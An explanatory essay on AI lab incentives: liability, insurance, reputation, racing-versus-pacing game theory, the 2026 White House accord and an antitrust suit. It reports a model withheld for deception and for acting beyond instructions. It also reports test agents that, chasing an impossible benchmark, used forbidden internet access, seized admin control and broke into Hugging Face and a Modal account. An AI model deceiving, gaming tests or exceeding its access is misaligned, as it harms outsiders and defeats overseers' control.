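Regulation could fill these gaps, but Askell and colleagues doubt it will be easy, because regulators need to understand the technology in detail, companies can move to a more lenient country, and an AI system may do its damage faster than officials can respond. In 2019, few laws were aimed at AI. California has since passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Trout (2026) writes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that the act protects whistleblowers and requires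 major AI companies to report their safeguards to the government. These rules give regulators better information but don't make companies pay for the harm they cause.

A sudden leap in AI capabilities would weaken most of these pressures at once. The company that made it might gain such a large advantage that it no longer needed to satisfy customers, and courts might be unable to enforce judgments against it. Askell and colleagues therefore suggest that in this case, preventive measures such as international oversight may work better than penalties after harm occurs. To study the worst case, they assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this is true.

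### When the harm is larger than the company

Lawsuits can already cost AI companies large sums. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to settle a copyright suit for $1.5 billion, and that a Florida jury awarded more than $240 million over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot software. In both cases the victims were easy to identify and the harm was small relative to the company's resources.

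The economist Steven Shavell's 1986 paper *The Judgment Proof Problem* examines companies that are judgment-proof, meaning that they cannot pay the full damages they owe. Such companies have too little reason to be careful. Suppose that a $2 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It would reduce society's expected loss by $5 billion, so it is worth buying. But a lab that can pay at most $300 billion would reduce its own expected loss by only $1.5 billion (0.5 per cent of $300 billion), so it makes more money by skipping the precaution. The precaution would pay for itself only if the lab could pay at least $400 billion in damages.

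A measure that halved the size of the disaster, leaving its probability at 1 per cent, would also save society $5 billion, but it would save the lab nothing because a disaster of either size would bankrupt it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in Noema that once the harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting the missing money earlier, through punitive damages (damages beyond compensation) for accidents small enough that the company survives to pay. In the example, the lab cannot pay $700 billion of the trillion, and a 1 per cent chance of that shortfall is an expected loss of $7 billion. If near misses of the same kind have a 10 per cent chance, charging the lab $70 billion for one recovers the $7 billion on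 average. A precaution that halves both chances then saves the lab an expected $3.5 billion in punitive damages on top of the original $1.5 billion, for a total of $5 billion, which equals the precaution's value to society.

The scheme depends on near misses being fairly common. If the chance of one is only 2 per cent, the charge has to be $350 billion, which is more than the lab can pay. Weil concedes that the scheme would work poorly where decision-makers expect few warning shots.

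A lab might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. In the example, it could profitably spend up to $3.5 billion on halving near misses alone. Weil accepts this danger in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and replies that damages should depend heavily on how far preventing the small harm also prevents the large one. A court would have to estimate the size of that effect for a disaster that has never happened.

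American law would also have to change. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* names two obstacles: victims must prove negligence, and the law tightly limits punitive damages. Weil would remove the first through strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Weil's 2024 article responds to Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who give liability a smaller role, as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation is in place.

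### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would raise the sum that victims can collect. In Weil's version, outlined in a talk notice (Harvard College, 2026), the required cover grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. The lab in the example would break even on the precaution if it had $100 billion of cover on top of its own $300 billion and the insurer cut the premium to match the lower risk.

Trout, who works for a company in the AI insurance business, expects insurers to do more than pay claims. A homeowner deciding whether to fireproof a house ignores the benefit to the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street gains from it. An insurer of several labs would have reason to inspect them, demand safeguards and pay for research that they all need. Insurers can also judge the risk of rare disasters better than one might expect. According to Trout, insurers in the 1970s estimated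 that serious nuclear incidents would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time gave a rate of 1 in 20,000.

Labs cannot currently buy insurance on this scale. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, though one source said that figure was too high. Even $300 million is only 0.03 per cent of $1 trillion. Asianet Newsable quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that caused losses everywhere at once. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, according to Trout, and many then limited their terrorism cover or left the market.

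Insurers are also withdrawing from smaller AI risks. Insurance Journal (July 2026) described growing interest in three standard clauses that exclude harm from generative AI, and a broader "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley. According to the opinion article *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026), state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to use such exclusions. That figure does not show how many policies contain the exclusions, which affect businesses that use AI as well as those that build it. A business without cover has a new reason to ask its supplier for safer products, but only to prevent harms it could be sued for.

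The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will set prices that reward safer AI. Insurance can also encourage recklessness, because the insurer pays for the harm, and Trout concedes that insurers sometimes get a better return from spending on lawyers than on safety. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by the insurer have stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. If cover is scarce, large companies may insure themselves through a subsidiary, which adds no independent check. Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that the labs would own together, or failing that a compulsory pool. Either would need enough capital to survive the disaster it covered.

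### Reputation as a reward for care

Reputation can reward safety without a court or an insurer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which one lab's responsible practices attract talent and other labs copy them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei reports that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

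This account comes from a chief executive describing a strategy that also suits the company. The mechanism is plausible, but recruits can reward only what they can see from outside, and much of the danger lies in how a lab trains and tests its models internally. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, whose progress also speeds up the field. In the earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei asks for industry-wide coordination and government support, which would hardly be necessary if reputation were enough.

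A better test came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said OpenAI held the model back because it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. A lab that cared only about speed would probably have released it.

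OpenAI gave up less than it seems by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, however. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so its customers already had new products. A model that deceives its users is also a worse product, and markets supply reliability for the buyer better than any other part of safety. Reputation also can't be separated from legal pressure here, because on the same day Florida asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

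### When one company's accident hurts them all

If the public cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, an accident at one company hurts the reputations of the others. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this the "reputation commons problem" in 2002. This shared damage is evidence for treating trust as a common-pool resource. A company can respond by making its own record visible, so that outsiders stop blaming it for its rivals' failures, or by working with them to raise everyone's standards.

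The American chemical industry took the second course after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, with a code of conduct called Responsible Care. Barnett and King (2008) found that an accident at one chemical company had tended to hurt the share prices of others, and that this effect shrank after the code appeared. But King and Lenox (2000) had found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members, at a time when the scheme had no real penalties. Together, the studies suggest that an industry can repair its shared reputation without becoming much safer.

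Nuclear operators did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, grades them and shows the grades to the heads of the other utilities. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) is a history of the institute. Peer pressure worked on most operators, but the owner of the Peach Bottom plant resisted the institute's criticism for years, until the federal regulator shut the plant down in 1987. The utilities also had little to gain by racing, since most sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices. AI labs compete for the same customers, and no federal regulator has comparable powers over them.

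A shared loss of trust also changes the game less than a fine does. In the running example, it increases D, the loss both sides suffer after a catastrophe. At a risk of 5 per cent, D would have to grow from 9W to more than 19W to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. No increase in D would make restraint the better choice when a rival is racing, because the lab that held back would lose trust too.

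### Who paid for the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lopez writes that the agents were trying to beat a benchmark whose tasks were often impossible. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) blames management. By its timeline, an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access on 26 May but did not shut the agents down. After an alert on 27 June, staff advised that the test could continue. Another alert, on 5 July, showed that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal tool. OpenAI still resumed the work on 7 July, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began three days later.

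Hugging Face bore the first costs of investigating the attack. It used an open model on its own machines to review more than 17,000 actions because commercial AI tools refused to process the attack code, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Its CEO, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of the agents' activity and $100 million worth of computing power for research on defences. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the agents had also entered a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal.

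The incident has also had consequences for OpenAI, which stopped training the models involved, published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating. The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has sued OpenAI, accusing it of "externalizing the harms" of its decisions and saying that the incident diverted the group's staff and money (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Under a 2025 California law, OpenAI cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed a bill that would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems.

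California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. The state also seeks restitution and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted each of the 80 or so alleged losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total about $200,000. A court could count differently, and an order that slowed development might cost OpenAI far more than any fine.

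Low damages alone would not prove that the law had failed, since Amodei judges that the incident did minimal economic harm. But he also fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Weil would add punitive damages for this kind of near miss, but none of the payments that California seeks depends on how much worse the incident could have been.

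Market pressure had little influence on the decision to resume the test. The agents included a model that OpenAI had not yet released, so no customer could have refused to buy it, and the first people harmed were outsiders. OpenAI might have stopped on 5 July if it had expected to pay more for the harm. That expectation would have helped less if the staff did not understand the alerts, which is the problem of limited company knowledge that Askell and colleagues described in 2019.

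## Choosing a policy that fits the diagnosis

A larger penalty might have stopped OpenAI's test in July, but penalties are only one kind of remedy and do not suit every diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Binding rules with penalties | Every lab gains by breaking a promise, so the payoffs have to change |
| Stag hunt | Verification and conditional promises | Every lab wants to hold back once it is confident that the others will |
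| Public good | Public funding and sharing of research | A lab bears the full cost of safety research but gets only part of the benefit |
| Commons | Limits on use, monitoring and graduated sanctions | Each user takes from a stock that all of them need |
| Harm already internalised | Courts and disclosure, and little else | Labs already have reason to prevent the harm |

Graduated sanctions, which Ostrom found in many long-lasting commons, start small and rise for repeat offenders. Several rows can apply at once. Published safety research is a public good, so the case for funding it doesn't depend on which game the labs are playing. The last row fits a product's reliability for its buyer far better than it fits catastrophic risk, where bankruptcy limits what a lab can lose.

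### Mistaking one game for the other

In the running example with a 5 per cent risk, a lab that breaks a mutual promise to hold back gains 0.5W. Signatures and shared principles do not change that gain. To deter violations, the expected penalty must exceed 0.5W, so if inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine must be more than W, the value of winning.

The opposite mistake is to treat a stag hunt as an unavoidable race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race is under way, because it creates fear and discourages cooperation on safety. They did not measure how strongly such talk affects decisions, but even a small effect could change a lab's choice. With a 15 per cent risk, the trust threshold is 63 per cent. A lab that is 70 per cent sure of its rival's restraint expects to lose 0.66W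 by holding back and 0.76W by racing, so it holds back. If speeches calling a race inevitable lower its confidence to 60 per cent, the expected losses become 0.88W and 0.84W, so it races.

When nobody knows which game the labs are in, a binding rule with penalties is a safer choice than verification alone, provided that a government will pass the rule and can enforce it. Penalties also help in a stag hunt, where a certain penalty of 0.2W for racing would lower the threshold from 63 to 48 per cent. Verification without penalties does much less in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where it mainly shows each lab that the other is cheating.

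### When firms can watch each other

Unlike the players in the running example, who choose only once, labs can watch a rival and change speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether two firms that care only about profit would slow down under these conditions without a government forcing them to.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means staying at the threshold by advancing at speed g.

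A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2. Profits then grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1 if both firms race and at g times that rate, or 0.5, if both pace. Racing together adds 0.5 to the growth rate, so both firms prefer it to pacing together if the hazard, the rate at which disasters arrive, is below 0.5. The general formula for this lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β).

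The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. By slowing to speed g, the leader gives up (1 − g)α = 1 in growth, so even a brief slowdown is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 1.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | Nearest simple game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing | Deadlock |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Stag hunt |
| Above 1 | Only pacing | Harmony |

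The effective hazard is the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual risk, which may rise over time. The names in the last column are an interpretation, but they follow from the firms' preferences. The prisoner's dilemma is not among them because a firm that starts racing gets no time to race alone at its rival's expense. The rival sees the move at once and can race too. In the middle region, the threat of this response is enough to sustain pacing.

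In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader has reached the safety threshold with a small lead. If the leader races at once, it earns 0.345 per unit of its initial profit. If it paces and the follower catches up but keeps racing, it earns 0.340. If the follower catches up and then paces too, the model's formulas give the leader 0.370. The leader should therefore pace if it thinks there is at least a 17 per cent chance that the follower will do the same.

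The deadlock region is a serious problem for the rest of the world because both firms still prefer to race at any constant hazard below 0.5. A hazard of 0.5 means a 39 per cent chance of disaster in the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. Restraint would require a law that the firms would oppose. Public funding can also change the game by speeding up safety research. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4. But funding cannot guarantee a good outcome, because Fudenberg and Koh find that when risk climbs steadily from zero above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities.

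### Hidden models

Labs often use an AI model internally for some time before they release it. An extension of the game-theoretic model adds a delay before a firm's new capability becomes visible to its rival and begins to earn profits and create risk. A firm that secretly races throughout the delay builds a lead before its rival can react, which brings back the temptation payoff of the prisoner's dilemma.

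The table applies the paper's formula to constant hazards, using the values of α, β and g and the discount rate of 3 from the paper's examples. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.

| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |

Pacing can last regardless of the delay if the hazard is above 1, but it cannot last if the hazard is below 0.5. Between those values, secrecy can determine whether pacing lasts. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to evaluators who work inside the company.

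The model is simplified in several ways. Safety advances on its own, so firms cannot speed it up by spending more or slow it down by neglecting it. Both firms know exactly where the threshold is and how dangerous crossing it would be, whereas real labs disagree about the risk. There are only two firms, and they ignore the harm to everyone else. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they considered that harm. The model's AI systems are also harmless until release, unlike the unreleased system in the Hugging Face incident.

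### The pacing plan and the White House accord

Staff at the labs asked for a slowdown mechanism before their employers did. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signatories wanted Washington to back work between countries on the means of slowing AI development when necessary.

Amodei borrowed the phrase in September for a plan with three steps:

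1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that an employee has. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step is the stag hunt remedy, and it addresses the secrecy problem. The limits in the second step would need penalties if the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei estimates that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He also expects that the labs would lose no commercial advantage through coordinated pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, a leader has to let its rival catch up before the two can pace together.

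Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the slowdown, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, voiced support too.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. The companies also agreed to meet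 regularly to update safety standards. On enforcement, they said only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. It therefore does nothing to solve a prisoner's dilemma. It could help more in a stag hunt, because outside auditors can assure companies that their rivals are cooperating. But these auditors report to the audited company's own board, and their findings can reassure a rival only if the rival sees them.

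Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and in November he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without restraint), and pacing. The first three mostly produce information. The last two would restrict what a lab may do, and a law could penalize violations, which is necessary if the problem is a prisoner's dilemma.

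### What the labs' moves reveal

A move is evidence about which game labs are in only if they would make it in one game and not in the other. Most of the moves labs made in autumn 2026 don't meet this condition.

| Move | In a prisoner's dilemma | In a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Praise pacing or sign a voluntary accord | Yes, it costs little | Yes |
| Admit embedded evaluators | Perhaps, but secret racing becomes harder | Yes |
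| Support a law that binds every lab | Yes, mutual restraint beats mutual racing | Yes |
| Slow down alone while rivals race | No | No |
| Keep to a verified joint slowdown without penalties | No, unless it fears retaliation | Yes |

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, so signing it required especially little of them. Admitting evaluators requires more, and it is the most informative step so far because a lab that plans to race in secret has the most to lose from observers with an employee's access. Amodei reports that evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. But evaluators do not slow a lab that is willing to race openly.

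The lack of a unilateral slowdown is weak evidence that the labs' concern is insincere, though critics sometimes treat it as proof. Slowing down alone is a mistake in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. A more useful test would be a small joint slowdown that outsiders could check and labs could leave without penalty. A lab that stayed when leaving would have been profitable would show stag hunt preferences, or at least a concern for future cooperation.

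No such test has taken place, and there is little public sign that any lab has slowed capabilities development. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the company announced a range of more autonomous products, including a personal assistant, on the day of the accord. Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay would relieve some pressure from shareholders, although the company was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In November, Amodei wrote that everything was now happening faster.

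Some promises in the labs' safety policies depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. When Anthropic adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped an earlier promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind. Under the new version, Anthropic promises a delay if its leaders believe both that the company leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

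OpenAI's clause covers what OpenAI may do if a rival is careless, and Anthropic's covers what Anthropic will do if it is ahead. To sustain pacing in a stag hunt, labs also need to commit to slowing down when rivals verifiably do the same. Without that commitment, a clause that permits weaker safeguards can make matters worse, since each lab may see the other's exception as a reason to prepare its own.

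### The antitrust dispute

Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking the law. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging an illegal agreement under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. They want triple damages and a court order against the slowdown. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

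Some critics see the request for a waiver as an attempt to get legal cover for a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks until Washington provides leadership. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow. A slowdown could protect the leading labs' profits, and the cost of evaluators and audits would burden small newcomers most.

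Whether labs need an antitrust exemption depends on what they want to agree about. They can exchange information about accidents or set testing standards with much less legal risk than if they agree on how fast to improve their products. Good intentions are a poor defence for an agreement on speed. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. Amodei therefore has reason to think that a private pact on speed would need government help. But a law that directly limited each lab's speed would not require a pact. Officials, rather than the market leaders, would set the limit, and they could exempt companies too small to build dangerous models.

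Labs might also slow down without any agreement, each watching the others, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. Section 1 does not forbid competitors from acting alike independently. But clear public promises, which build trust in a stag hunt, are also what the plaintiffs cite as proof of an agreement.

The threat of damages can change the game the labs are playing. If mutual restraint costs each lab an expected 0.2W in damages, the trust threshold at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe rises from 63 to 74 per cent. At the same risk, an expected cost above 0.5W would turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Damages would probably be far smaller than the value of winning, but a court order against cooperation could do more harm than they would.

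### Different companies and countries

One diagnosis may not fit every company that signed the accord. A leader that slows down first gives up part of its lead. That gives laggards time to catch up, so they may find it easy to endorse slowing down. Nvidia sells chips to the other signatories, so it may well prefer that they all race. Labs that disagree about the risk would also need different incentives.

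The US government could bind all the American labs, but the United States and China have no shared government, so an agreement between them would have to rest on inspection and the threat of retaliation. Inspection would also be harder than among American labs, because neither country is likely to give the other's evaluators the same access to its labs that an employee has. Either country could then hide its progress for longer, which makes pacing less stable at moderate levels of risk.

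In autumn 2026, Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and he wants further safety coordination alongside continued export controls. But *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reports that President Trump turned down calls for such cooperation in early October, despite progress at a summit with President Xi. A hotline can help after an accident, but it cannot show either side how capable the other's unreleased models are.
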